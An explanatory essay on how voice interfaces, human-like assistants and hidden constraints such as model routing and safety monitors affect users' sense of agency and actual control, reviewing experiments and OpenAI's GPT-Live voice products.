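*Words of Agency*, by Pascolini, Stephenson and colleagues at the University of East Anglia, reports three experiments that did find binding for speech. Each had 32 participants before a few exclusions. Participants reproduced the gap between an action and a tone by holding down a key. The figures below are the reproduced gap divided by the real one, so a lower number means the gap seemed shorter.

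| What came before the tone | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control event that nobody caused | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Participant pressed a key | 0.92 | – | – |
| Participant said "go" | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Experimenter pressed a key in view | 0.92 | – | – |
| Experimenter said "go", face not visible | – | 0.92 | – |
| Experimenter said "go", face visible | – | – | 0.86 |
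| Synthetic voice said "go" | – | 0.97 | 0.92, with an avatar |

When people said "go" themselves, the gap seemed significantly shorter than in the control condition every time. The researchers measured the gap from the end of the word. If speakers instead timed it from the beginning, they should have reproduced longer gaps, which would have worked against binding. In the second and third experiments, the control sound lasted as long as a typical spoken "go", which made the comparison fairer.

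The first experiment compared voice and key directly and found no significant difference in binding or in people's ratings of how much control they had over the tone. This leaves open whether the two differ, for the same reason that Limerick's results do. The sample was large enough to detect only fairly big effects, and the key showed slightly more binding on average.

The synthetic voice triggered the tone as reliably as a human one, but produced no binding. People also rated their control higher when they spoke than when they listened to the experimenter or the computer. A machine's voice therefore doesn't seem to make listeners feel they caused what follows. But these listeners hadn't asked the computer to speak, and someone who has just given an assistant an instruction might respond differently.

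An experiment with more practical commands supports Limerick's conclusion. In *How latency, action modality and display modality influence the sense of agency*, Winkler, Stiens and colleagues (2019) had 31 people turn on a lamp, a tablet and a computer in a virtual room, either by voice or by pressing a button. Participants saw the room in a headset or on a monitor, and each object responded after 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds. The implicit measure showed a weaker sense of agency with voice than with the button. Participants' own ratings, the explicit measure, showed the same difference in the headset but not on the monitor. Switching from the monitor to the headset did not significantly change either measure, which is further evidence that immersion alone has little effect on how much control people feel.

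*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) cites the 2015 paper for the claim that voice commands can diminish the sense of agency. Winkler's experiment would be better support. Together, the studies make a modest loss of felt control plausible for some spoken commands, but they don't show that speech generally reduces it. None of them used a current AI assistant, which may answer at length, ask questions and take several steps before anything happens.

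### Hearing one's own voice

Hearing their own voice also affects how strongly people feel that they are the ones speaking. Ryu Ohata, Hiroshi Imamizu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested this in *I Hear My Voice; Therefore I Spoke* (2022) by distorting the pitch of people's voices. In the first experiment, with 29 people, the time between action and outcome seemed shorter to participants when they heard their voice undistorted. In the second, with 28 people, mismatches between movement and sensation affected judgements of agency less for speech than for hand movements.

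In a follow-up, *Hearing one's own voice shapes explicit agency via retrospective influence*, people pressed a key that played a recording of their voice. They rated their agency higher when the voice was undistorted, but this had little or no effect on binding. Hearing their own voice can therefore strengthen people's sense that they caused a sound even when they didn't speak, but its effect on binding may depend on speaking.

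When someone asks a voice assistant to turn on a lamp, she normally hears her own voice undistorted, which should help her feel that she gave the command. But she can't tell from hearing her voice whether the command turned on the lamp.

### Why might speech feel different?

Limerick and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that speech uses working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind, which people also need for recalling facts and solving problems. Moving a hand interferes with these tasks much less, so people can easily walk while talking but find it hard to think while talking. Other research has found that filling up working memory lowers the sense of agency.

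This explanation fits a long conversation with an assistant better than it fits the experiment, because repeatedly saying "Go" takes very little memory. Researchers could test it by having people press a key while repeating an irrelevant word aloud. If speaking takes up the memory that agency depends on, binding for the key should fall to about the level for a voice command. They could also give people digits to remember and see whether the gap between voice and key widens. *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* describes an experiment that varied people's mental workload and whether they or the computer triggered a sound. Researchers could build on it by adding a spoken condition.

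The second explanation is that speech provides fewer sensory cues. Pressing a key provides touch, sound, sight and the feeling of the finger moving, while speaking provides mainly sound and the feeling of the mouth moving. Limerick and colleagues suggest a continuum with tapping one's own skin at the top, then keys, then voice. Bergström and colleagues later found that players' ratings of control did not follow this order for skin and keys, so at best the order may describe only binding.

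The theory behind this explanation also doesn't say that more cues always produce more agency. If the cues have independent errors, combining them gives an estimate with this variance:

combined variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Combining two cues with variances of 1 and 4 gives an estimate with a variance of 0.8, and adding a third cue with a variance of 1 reduces that to 0.44. This added precision can also make people more certain that they did not cause something, so extra cues should raise the sense of agency only when they indicate that the person was responsible.

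Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions*, removed touch as a cue by having 108 people move a thumb through a laser beam instead of pressing a key. Binding appeared when the outcome followed after 250 milliseconds, but not after 550 or 850. They cite an earlier study that found binding for ordinary key presses at delays of up to 1,050 milliseconds. Without touch, people may need a faster response to feel that an action and its result belong together. But the experiment did not include ordinary key presses for comparison. Pascolini's speakers also had no key to touch, yet they showed binding over gaps of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds. Either speech has other cues that make up for touch, or the two methods produce different results.

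Testing an added cue would be more useful to designers. In a thesis, Evangelou (2025) found that devices that create a sensation of touch in mid-air can increase people's reported agency. A phone could vibrate when it recognises a spoken command. To find out whether touch matters or only the extra information about timing, researchers would need to compare the vibration with a light that comes on at the same moment.

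If binding mainly reflects predictability, as Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude, timing may explain more than touch does. Users can predict when a key press will register more easily than when a recogniser will detect that they have finished speaking. If that uncertainty lowers binding, a faster and more regular response should help even if it adds no new sensation.

### What a screen keeps

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2000 that speech is slow for presenting information and hard to review or edit because it is transient. In 2014, Matthew Aylett and colleagues listed recognition errors, delays and background noise among the obstacles to using speech. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but speech is still transient.

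Suppose an assistant reads out ten flights to a traveller, using 25 words for each. At 150 words a minute this takes 100 seconds, and by the end she has probably forgotten the second flight's arrival time. A screen shows all ten at once, and she can look back at any of them. The options may be the same, but she can choose well only if she can compare them. With voice, she is more likely to take whatever the assistant recommends, so the order and wording of its answer influence her choice more.

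The lack of a display also makes errors harder to catch. If the software gets each detail of a booking right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about one in ten bookings with five details will contain a mistake (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10). On a form, a traveller can see "15 May" where she wanted "5 May" and change that field. If a voice assistant says only "Your flight is booked", she won't notice the mistake until later. The assistant can read the details back before it books, but she then has to listen to all five to check one, and the software may mishear her correction.

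Stopping an assistant by voice also depends on speech recognition. A stop button needs only a press, but a spoken "stop" works only if the system is listening while it talks, can tell the user's voice from its own, and recognizes the word before the action is complete. If a payment goes through one second after the assistant announces it, a user who can reach the stop button in half a second can prevent it, but a spoken command that takes 1.2 seconds to say and process will be too late. Software that can listen and speak at the same time reduces this problem, but the assistant may stop talking when interrupted and still send the payment.

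With an open microphone, an assistant can also act without the user's command, which lowers ΔP. It may take speech from a television or another person in the room as an instruction. Someone who comes home to find the heating on may be unable to tell who or what turned it on, unless the system keeps a record she can read.

Most of these losses come from removing the display rather than from a lifelike voice. A phone that accepts spoken requests can avoid them by showing the transcript, the draft booking and a cancel button. In the 2015 experiments, speakers had nothing to review or correct and the recogniser nearly always worked, so any loss of felt control would have been greater than the loss of actual control. But someone who feels uneasy about booking a flight by voice may be right that she has less control.

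### When voice gives people more control

People who can't easily use their hands or see a screen may have more control when they speak to a machine than when they press buttons. Suppose a man with a severe tremor hits the right button on his phone in 60% of attempts, while his voice assistant carries out 90% of his spoken requests. If nobody else operates the lights, switching to speech raises ΔP for turning on a lamp from 0.60 to 0.90. For someone who can't press the button at all, it rises from zero to 0.90. These gains would easily outweigh a somewhat weaker feeling of agency.

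The advantage of speech depends on whether the software recognizes what he says. If his condition also affects his speech and the assistant carries out only 40% of his requests, the button is still the better control, even though he often misses it. Averages from experiments with young, healthy volunteers can't show which control is better for a particular person, but having that person try both would.

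Information that stays on screen helps blind people less unless software can read it to them. Screen readers do this, and let users move back through a text, repeat a line or hear a word spelled out. An assistant that speaks its answer only once offers less control, even if its voice is far more natural. For a blind traveller comparing ten flights, being able to say "go back to the second one" matters more than how human the reply sounds.

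The task matters as well as the person. *Voice or Text?* (2026) studied how 40 people experienced spoken and written agents in two tasks, planning a holiday and navigating in a car. Planning a holiday involves comparing many options, which is easier on a screen. A driver must keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, so a spoken command may be the only one she can safely give.

In all these cases, people need to be able to do more by voice than start an action. If the man with the tremor can order groceries by speaking but has to find a small button on the screen to cancel them, he can place an order more easily than he can stop it.

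## Do people hand over more to an AI that seems human?

An interface without a cancel button directly limits what users can do. A lifelike assistant might also reduce their control indirectly, because users may have every button they need but not use them if the assistant seems like someone they can trust.

There is little evidence so far that people hand over more to an AI because it looks or sounds human. In one recent experiment, people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was friendlier. In another, people followed medical advice about equally often whether the voice giving it sounded human or mechanical.

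The worry depends on a chain of four links:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Human-like cues make people feel they are with someone | Fair, but strongest for the belief that a person is in control, which doesn't depend on looks or voice |
| Feeling that they are with someone makes people trust it more | Fair for ratings, though much of the evidence is correlational |
| Trust makes people check less | Fair, but researchers rarely assign trust at random |
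| Less checking reduces people's influence on the result | Mixed, because checking helps only if the AI is wrong and the check is a good one |

Even if all four links are real, their combined effect could be weak. Suppose that each variable affects only the next one, and that a change of one standard deviation in any of them shifts the next by 0.3 standard deviations. The effect of human-like cues on the final outcome is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008 standard deviations, which is far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Evidence for the separate links therefore can't establish that the cues have a meaningful effect on what people do, so researchers have to vary the cues and measure people's behavior directly.

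Someone who could check an AI's answer but doesn't bother still has functional control. But trust can also make her lose some of that control by checking too late. If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and she trusts the AI enough not to look at her booking until a week later, she can no longer cancel it for free.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued that people treat computers as social actors, automatically applying social rules such as politeness even though they know that a computer has no feelings. In one test, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different one did, even though the computers communicated only through text on a screen. People soften their criticism in a similar way when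 speaking directly to the person they are criticizing.

When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment in 2023, she did not find the effect with desktop computers. She suggested that the theory may apply only to new kinds of technology. If so, people's social reactions to talking assistants may also fade as the assistants become familiar.

In 2002, Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a rival account, the threshold model. They argued that a virtual person influences a user socially only once it passes a threshold of realism, which depends on who the user thinks is operating it. A crude cartoon may be enough if she thinks a human is operating it, but its behaviour must be much more lifelike if she thinks a computer is. The threshold is lower for automatic reactions, such as flinching, than for considered ones.

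The two accounts differ on whether realism matters for AI assistants, which users generally know are software. If Reeves and Nass are right, a few social cues are enough, and a better face or voice may add little. Under the threshold model, lifelike behaviour is more likely to increase an assistant's influence.

### Does it matter who people think is in control?

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss combined 20 studies in which 911 people met a virtual human. The studies varied whether people believed that a person or a computer was controlling it, with about half in each group.

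People who believed a person was controlling the virtual human reported more social presence (Hedges' *g* = 0.65) and rated the virtual human more favourably (*g* = 0.30) than people who believed a computer was. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen person from the first group will report more social presence than one from the second about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for favourable ratings is 58%.

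The groups did not differ reliably in how they behaved towards the virtual human. Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that deliberate social responses, but not automatic behaviour, depend on who people think is controlling the virtual human.

This doesn't settle the argument between the two theories. If people treated computers exactly like people, the belief should not have affected social presence. The threshold model can explain the difference between feelings and behaviour because it sets a lower threshold for automatic reactions. But a model with such a movable threshold can also explain many other patterns.

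In the meta-analysis, a fairly large rise in social presence came with no reliable change in behaviour, which counts against the assumption that feeling more social presence changes what people do. However, checking an answer is a deliberate act, so it may follow the pattern for deliberate responses instead. The studies also averaged only 46 people each, and they varied what participants believed, whereas giving an assistant a better voice usually doesn't change that belief.

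### Faces and voices

Butz, Hepperle and Wölfel (2022), in *Influence of Visual Appearance of Agents on Presence, Attractiveness, and Agency*, compared four versions of an assistant in virtual reality: a voice with no body, an object, an object with human features, and a human figure. Appearance affected how pleasant and practical people found the system, but it did not affect presence or people's sense of agency. A human figure may therefore make an assistant more or less appealing without changing how much control users feel they have.

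A medical experiment came closer to measuring what people hand over. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then agreed with them or recommended another diagnosis, and they chose again. Each person heard four recommendations in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", and four in a flat, low-pitched synthetic voice. The advice was otherwise the same.

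After hearing two or three sentences from the AI, people without medical training changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when it disagreed with them and 1.2% when it agreed. Even a mechanical voice persuaded them. The type of voice made no significant difference to these rates, to people's confidence or to how long they took to decide, although they perceived the voices as markedly different.

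Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference between 45.7% and 1.2% as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That isn't a good measure of bias, because even a perfectly rational person would have no reason to change her answer when someone agrees with her. The comparison between voices is more useful, but it has two weaknesses:

- **Hesitations:** These may have made the human-like voice sound less certain, which could have cancelled out any advantage from its warmth. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues themselves cite research showing that such pauses affect how confident a speaker seems.
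- **No right answers:** The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. They could therefore measure how often people followed advice, but not how often they caught a mistake.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. According to a survey of the field cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people generally like human-like voices more and often trust them more, but evidence on persuasion is inconsistent. They also cite an experiment by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options stayed the same.

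### A month with a talking chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people come to depend on a lifelike voice over time, which a short experiment can't show. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

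In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that these benefits shrank among heavy users. The revised version, from October, reported no significant effects of using voice rather than text. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 327 people, which gives a comparison of two groups an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large average effect of voice is therefore unlikely. The result for heavy use is harder to interpret because the researchers did not decide how much each person used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more.

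Emotional dependence is also different from accepting an answer without checking it. For example, someone may follow a navigation app's wrong directions without feeling any attachment to the app.

### Who checks the answer?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly measured whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three answers, chosen at random, were wrong, and the rest were right. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual.

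Each participant used either a warm chatbot or a neutral one throughout. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is better evidence of checking than asking them afterwards.

Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. Warmth instead made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest people were probably more uncertain on those questions.

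This doesn't fit the chain very well. If warmth mainly affects how people judge an answer, a designer can't prevent the problem just by making sources easier to open. But warmth is a style of writing, so a plain text box can seem warmer than a lifelike avatar. The participants also earned ten pence for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to spend time checking. People might check more before booking a flight or taking a medicine.

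#### More trust or worse judgement?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments on AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. People can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it badly and follow it anyway. One experiment it lists used a difficult quiz in which a chatbot gave both true and false answers. The researchers studied the chatbot's politeness and used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) and how willing they were to accept answers in general (response bias).

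Sensitivity, written *d′*, is:

*d′* = *z*(share of correct answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Warm, and users become more trusting | 90% | 57% | 1.1 |
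| Warm, and users become worse at spotting errors | 80% | 57% | 0.7 |

In the second row, users are more willing to accept every answer but just as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Even so, acceptance rises by 17 points for wrong answers and only 10 for correct ones. So when warmth raises agreement with wrong answers, it may only have made people more trusting in general. A warning that makes users more cautious could correct that general bias, but it wouldn't help them recognize which answers are wrong.

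#### Does checking help?

Suppose an assistant gets ten answers in a hundred wrong, and its user checks half of all answers and catches 80% of the errors in the ones she checks. On average, she catches four errors and misses six. If a friendlier assistant leads her to check only 30% of answers, she misses 7.6. If the assistant makes only one error in a hundred answers, the same change raises the average number of missed errors from 0.60 to 0.76. The harm from checking less therefore depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its errors are.

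Whether checking helps also depends on how people check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. They cite a set of five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news articles. They also cite a study in which chatbot users visited fewer outside websites than search engine users but performed no worse.

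People can check facts less even when the AI doesn't seem especially human. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, in which people with access to AI answers checked facts less and were less accurate than people without them. They also cite work in which a conversational format made information seem more credible than static text did and made errors harder to detect. The conversational format may matter more than an added voice or face.

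### Sharing a task with Bobby

An assistant that can act on its own also raises the question of how much control its user feels she has. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) studied this in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, using a very simple virtual partner called Bobby, shown to participants as a smiling emoji.

A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if they waited so long that the circle turned red. They played alone or with Bobby, who could also stop the circle. In the second experiment, they also played while Bobby only watched. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants reproduced that gap by holding down a key, then rated their control on a scale from 1 to 100.

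The table covers only trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. It shows the gap as a share of the real time, and a lower share means more binding.

| Situation | Control, experiment 1 (123 people) | Gap, experiment 1 | Control, experiment 2 (102 people) | Gap, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watches | – | – | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

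When their partner, Bobby, could act, people reported less control than when they played alone, but showed more binding. When he only watched, neither measure changed significantly. Le and colleagues conclude that Bobby's ability to act, not his presence alone, caused both effects.

The ratings are good evidence for this, but the binding results are weaker. People rated their control significantly lower when Bobby could act than when he watched, but binding did not differ significantly. Le and colleagues suggest that binding rose because people could choose between pressing the key and leaving the job to Bobby. That is plausible, but they did not vary the choice separately.

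The paper attributes the lower ratings to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible when someone else could also act. But the ratings may have been accurate. When people played alone, the circle always turned red unless they stopped it, so pressing in time raised their chance of avoiding the worst loss from 0 to 1 (ΔP = 1). Bobby was set to act in 30% of trials, so a participant who did nothing would still avoid the worst loss 30% of the time, which reduces ΔP to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. When Bobby only watched, ΔP stayed at 1, and people's ratings hardly changed.

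People also stopped the circle less often with Bobby than alone, in 68% of trials compared with 82% in the first experiment. Bobby sometimes stopped the circle before they could, so the difference doesn't show how often they deliberately left it to him.

A more human-like partner might have had a stronger effect. Le and colleagues cite experiments by Ciardo and colleagues in which people reported less control when their partner was a physical robot that could also stop a balloon from bursting, but not when it was a mechanical pump. But in the first Bobby experiment, people's general tendency to see human qualities in machines did not correlate with their ratings or their binding. To find out whether realism matters, researchers would need to give Bobby a more lifelike face or voice while still having him act in 30% of trials.

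### Taking instructions from a chatbot

Some assistants tell users what to do instead of acting for them. *Social influences on the sense of agency* (Edwards, 2025), a master's thesis at McMaster University, compared actions that people chose freely with actions that another person or an onscreen chatbot told them to perform. One study measured binding and another asked people to rate their control. Binding and rated control were both highest when people chose freely, lower when a person instructed them and lowest when the chatbot did.

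An instruction takes away the choice of action, whoever gives it. If participants complied equally with both, they had no more functional control when they obeyed the person, yet they felt more in control. A chatbot that seemed more human might therefore make people feel better about following its instructions without giving them any more say. Critics of realistic interfaces fear something close to this, but Edwards compared a chatbot with a person, not a plain chatbot with a lifelike one. A person and a chatbot also differ in ways that a better voice can't remove, such as whether anyone will be offended by a refusal.

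### Could a social interface make people more critical?

A human-like assistant could also give people more influence. People often correct one another in conversation by saying "No, I meant Friday", asking "Are you sure?" or interrupting when they hear a mistake. A traditional form offers no obvious way to ask why it recommends something. Someone who feels she is talking to a person may also expect mistakes, whereas a number on a plain screen can seem as reliable as a calculator's answer.

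But the habits of conversation could also discourage criticism. If people are polite to computers, as Reeves and Nass argued, they may let a small mistake pass. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people forgave errors more readily when a chatbot was more human-like. Such forgiveness might keep someone using a generally good assistant after one bad answer, or keep them using a poor one.

Asking an assistant whether it is sure is also a weak check, because the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A question gives the user more influence if the assistant responds with a source she can inspect or a draft she can change.

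A direct test would give people the same assistant as text, a plain voice, a human-like voice and an animated face. Every version would make the same mistakes at the same points, and participants would earn money for catching them. Researchers would count how often participants interrupted the assistant, corrected it and opened sources, and how many errors remained at the end. If people interrupted the lifelike versions more but left just as many errors, the extra interruptions would not have given them more control over the result.

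## Does telling users about hidden constraints give them control?

Users can't object to a limit they don't know about, even if they can question an assistant's answers. Telling them about the limit helps them understand the system, but it gives them more control only if they have another option and learn of the limit before they have to choose.

### What can an interface hide?

A rule that a company publishes on its website can still be a hidden constraint for someone in the middle of a spoken conversation.

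| What the interface hides | Example | What a user who knew could do | What would let her change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | A voice app runs on a weaker model than the text version | Type the question instead | A choice of models |
| Who is operating | A person takes over from software in a customer-service chat | Decide how much to confide | A way to insist on one or the other |
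| Which rules apply | A shop has set up its phone agent to refuse refunds | Ask for the manager | An exception or an appeal |
| When the system intervenes | A safety filter redirects an answer halfway through | Rephrase, or look elsewhere | A review of the filter's decision |
| What can change later | A company replaces the model behind a familiar voice | Save her work and test the new version | The option of keeping the old model |

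Users can know about a limit without being able to change it. Suppose a voice assistant answers 70% of a woman's questions correctly and the text version answers 90%. If she doesn't know this, she asks everything aloud and gets the lower accuracy. If a notice tells her while she is at her desk, she can switch to typing. If she is driving, she is still limited to voice, though she can put off a decision until she is able to check the answer. A notice that she reads a week later can't help with decisions she has already made.

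Users benefit only because they have a keyboard within reach and know when to use it, since the notice doesn't improve either model. Publishing limits can also help people indirectly, by letting journalists and regulators compare services and press for better ones.

### ChatGPT's voice mode

In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people would guess. People tend to feel that the AI they can talk to should be the smartest one. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

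Chatbots can be wrong about themselves, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also describes ChatGPT's voice mode as using a base model similar to GPT-4o, which the company released in 2024. That description is on a help page about retiring text models, where someone talking to her phone had little reason to look.

The less lifelike option was sometimes better. ChatGPT's Standard voice turned speech into text, sent it to a language model and read out the reply, so it could use a current text model. Advanced voice processed sound directly and was faster and smoother. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber complained that Advanced sounded more human but gave shallower and less accurate answers. This is only one person's account, but the subscriber had tried both.

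The natural voice did not itself make the answers worse, since the model that OpenAI replaced it with on July 8, 2026 was both more natural and more capable. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the new model as full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. The model says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user talks, and it passes harder questions to a separate text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. Users could choose between three reasoning levels, called Instant, Medium and High.

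Willison (2026) called the new model very impressive in his blog post *Introducing GPT‑Live*. During the preview, though, it interrupted him to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, apparently including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He reported the problem, and it now seems to happen less.

OpenAI says that phrases such as "mhmm" let users know the model is following along. How much a user can learn from them depends on how often the model also says them when it has misunderstood. Suppose it says "mhmm" during 90% of the requests it interprets correctly and 80% of those it gets wrong. Hearing "mhmm" would then multiply the odds that the model has understood by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A user who was 90% sure it had understood should become about 91% sure. OpenAI has not published the real figures.

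### Choosing the model behind the voice

With GPT-Live, one voice can deliver the work of two models. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Live 1*, the voice model has a knowledge cutoff of July 31, 2025, and can pass reasoning and tool use to another system. Because the voice stays the same, listeners can't easily tell which model produced a particular sentence.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list several changes since the launch. From September 9, users could choose GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for the harder work, depending on their plan, and set the model's reasoning effort with the same controls as in text chat. These controls replaced the three voice levels. On October 15, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1.1, which uses a wider range of short phrases to tell users it is searching.

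Choosing the stronger model gives the user real control, but only over the questions that GPT-Live passes on to that model. Suppose GPT-Live passes on 30 of every 100 questions, so the choice doesn't affect the other 70. If the stronger model answers 90% of those 30 correctly and a weaker one would answer 80%, the user gets three more correct answers per 100 questions.

In September, OpenAI took an option away from subscribers on its Go plan by moving them from GPT-Live-1 to the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, with up to three hours of use a day. But it also stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to the mini model when they reached a voice limit, so they no longer had to wonder whether they had been switched.

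People who reach GPT-Live through another company's service have less choice. Developers can control the voice agent's tone, pace, tools and background model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Yelp uses GPT-Live to answer calls about restaurant reservations and food orders, but the callers choose none of these settings. If the agent won't accept a booking for nine people, the caller can't tell from its voice whether the restaurant set that limit or the software misunderstood her.

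### What does a speaker notice during a call?

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes checks on what users say and how the model replies. When these checks detect possible danger, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a safety message, show sources of support or end the call. The card's discussion of biological and chemical risks adds that monitors may "degrade user experience for repeated abuse".

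The last column below is an inference from OpenAI's descriptions, because its documents do not report any test of what speakers notice.

| Hidden constraint | Where OpenAI describes it | What a speaker might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The voice model depends on the plan | Help page and release notes | Weaker answers, if she has something to compare them with |
| Another model does the harder work | Launch post and release notes | A phrase such as one saying that it is searching |
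| A safeguard steers the answer | Launch post and system card | Possibly nothing, because the voice stays the same |
| A safeguard ends the call | Launch post and system card | The end of the call, but not necessarily the reason |
| A monitor makes the service worse | System card | Poorer service, but the card does not say in what way |

OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, has an entry on why a conversation may have ended. It lists usage limits, the maximum session length and the limit on how much conversation the model can take into account, but not safety interventions. A novelist whose call ends while she is discussing a poisoning could read this and conclude that she had talked for too long. She might then wait until the next day, even though rephrasing her question would have worked.

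She can read the transcript afterwards, but according to the help page, it may not exactly match what either side said, especially when speech overlaps. Interruptions often involve overlapping speech, so the transcript may be least reliable at the points she wants to check.

OpenAI is more open about one kind of intervention in text. According to its release notes for GPT-6 Astra, monitoring may pause or stop a conversation if agents seem to have misread the user's instructions, so that the user can review it and decide how to continue. Such a pause can increase users' functional control by letting them correct the mistake.

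### The case for interrupting

Safety interventions are often meant to give the user less control. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon should not be able to switch off the filter, and publishing exactly what triggers it would help them avoid it.

Voice also makes timing more important. A system can check a whole written answer before showing it, but a listener hears a spoken answer as the system produces it. OpenAI therefore argues that safeguards need to act while the model is speaking. For a teenager talking about suicide, being interrupted and directed to a crisis helpline may matter far more than having an uninterrupted conversation.

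In most of the system card's tests, the new models answered at least as safely as their predecessors. One exception was handling emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on recordings from real users, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, though the difference was not statistically significant. The tests somewhat favour the new models because OpenAI built them around cases that the old models had handled badly, and even an equally good model would probably do better on some of those cases by chance.

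The tests also score the safety of the model's answers and do not show how often the monitors interrupt harmless conversations. This matters because dangerous conversations are probably rare. In an invented example, 100 calls out of 100,000 are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous calls | 95 | 5 |
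| 99,900 harmless calls | 999 | 98,901 |

About 91% of the flagged calls are harmless, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all calls correctly. Waiting for several flags before making a user's service worse would protect most harmless users if the monitor's mistakes were random. It would do less for a toxicologist, whose work might trigger the same mistake every week.

A company can explain an intervention without revealing how to avoid it. For example, it could tell the caller that a safeguard ended the conversation and offer a review, but not say which words triggered the safeguard. Secretly degrading the service is harder to justify to people the monitor flagged by mistake, because they won't know there is anything to appeal and may blame the product or themselves for the poor answers.

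### When a company retires a voice

A company can also announce a change fully and still give users no say in it. OpenAI plans to retire Standard and Advanced voice on December 11, 2026, and automatically move anyone still using them to Live. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI to discontinue old ChatGPT voice modes from Dec 11*, OpenAI gave about a month's notice and said the change would let it simplify voice and focus on improving GPT-Live.

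OpenAI also said that virtually everyone using voice had already moved to the new model. That is weak evidence that they all preferred it, because OpenAI had made GPT-Live the default, so people who never open the settings count as having moved. Still, maintaining three voice systems takes staff and money, and a company can't reasonably keep every old model running for a few users.

Some of those users care a lot. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports complaints that Live interrupts people and fills pauses with "yeah" and "anyway". One user had been comforted for years by a voice called Vale, but found that GPT-Live's Vale did not sound quite the same. A voice can therefore change while keeping its name in the settings, so that users notice the change only by listening.

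In September 2025, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to retire Standard voice after users protested, as TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* describes. Users knew about the plan in time to object, so disclosure gave them some collective influence. But no individual user could choose to keep the old voice, and the reprieve lasted little more than a year.

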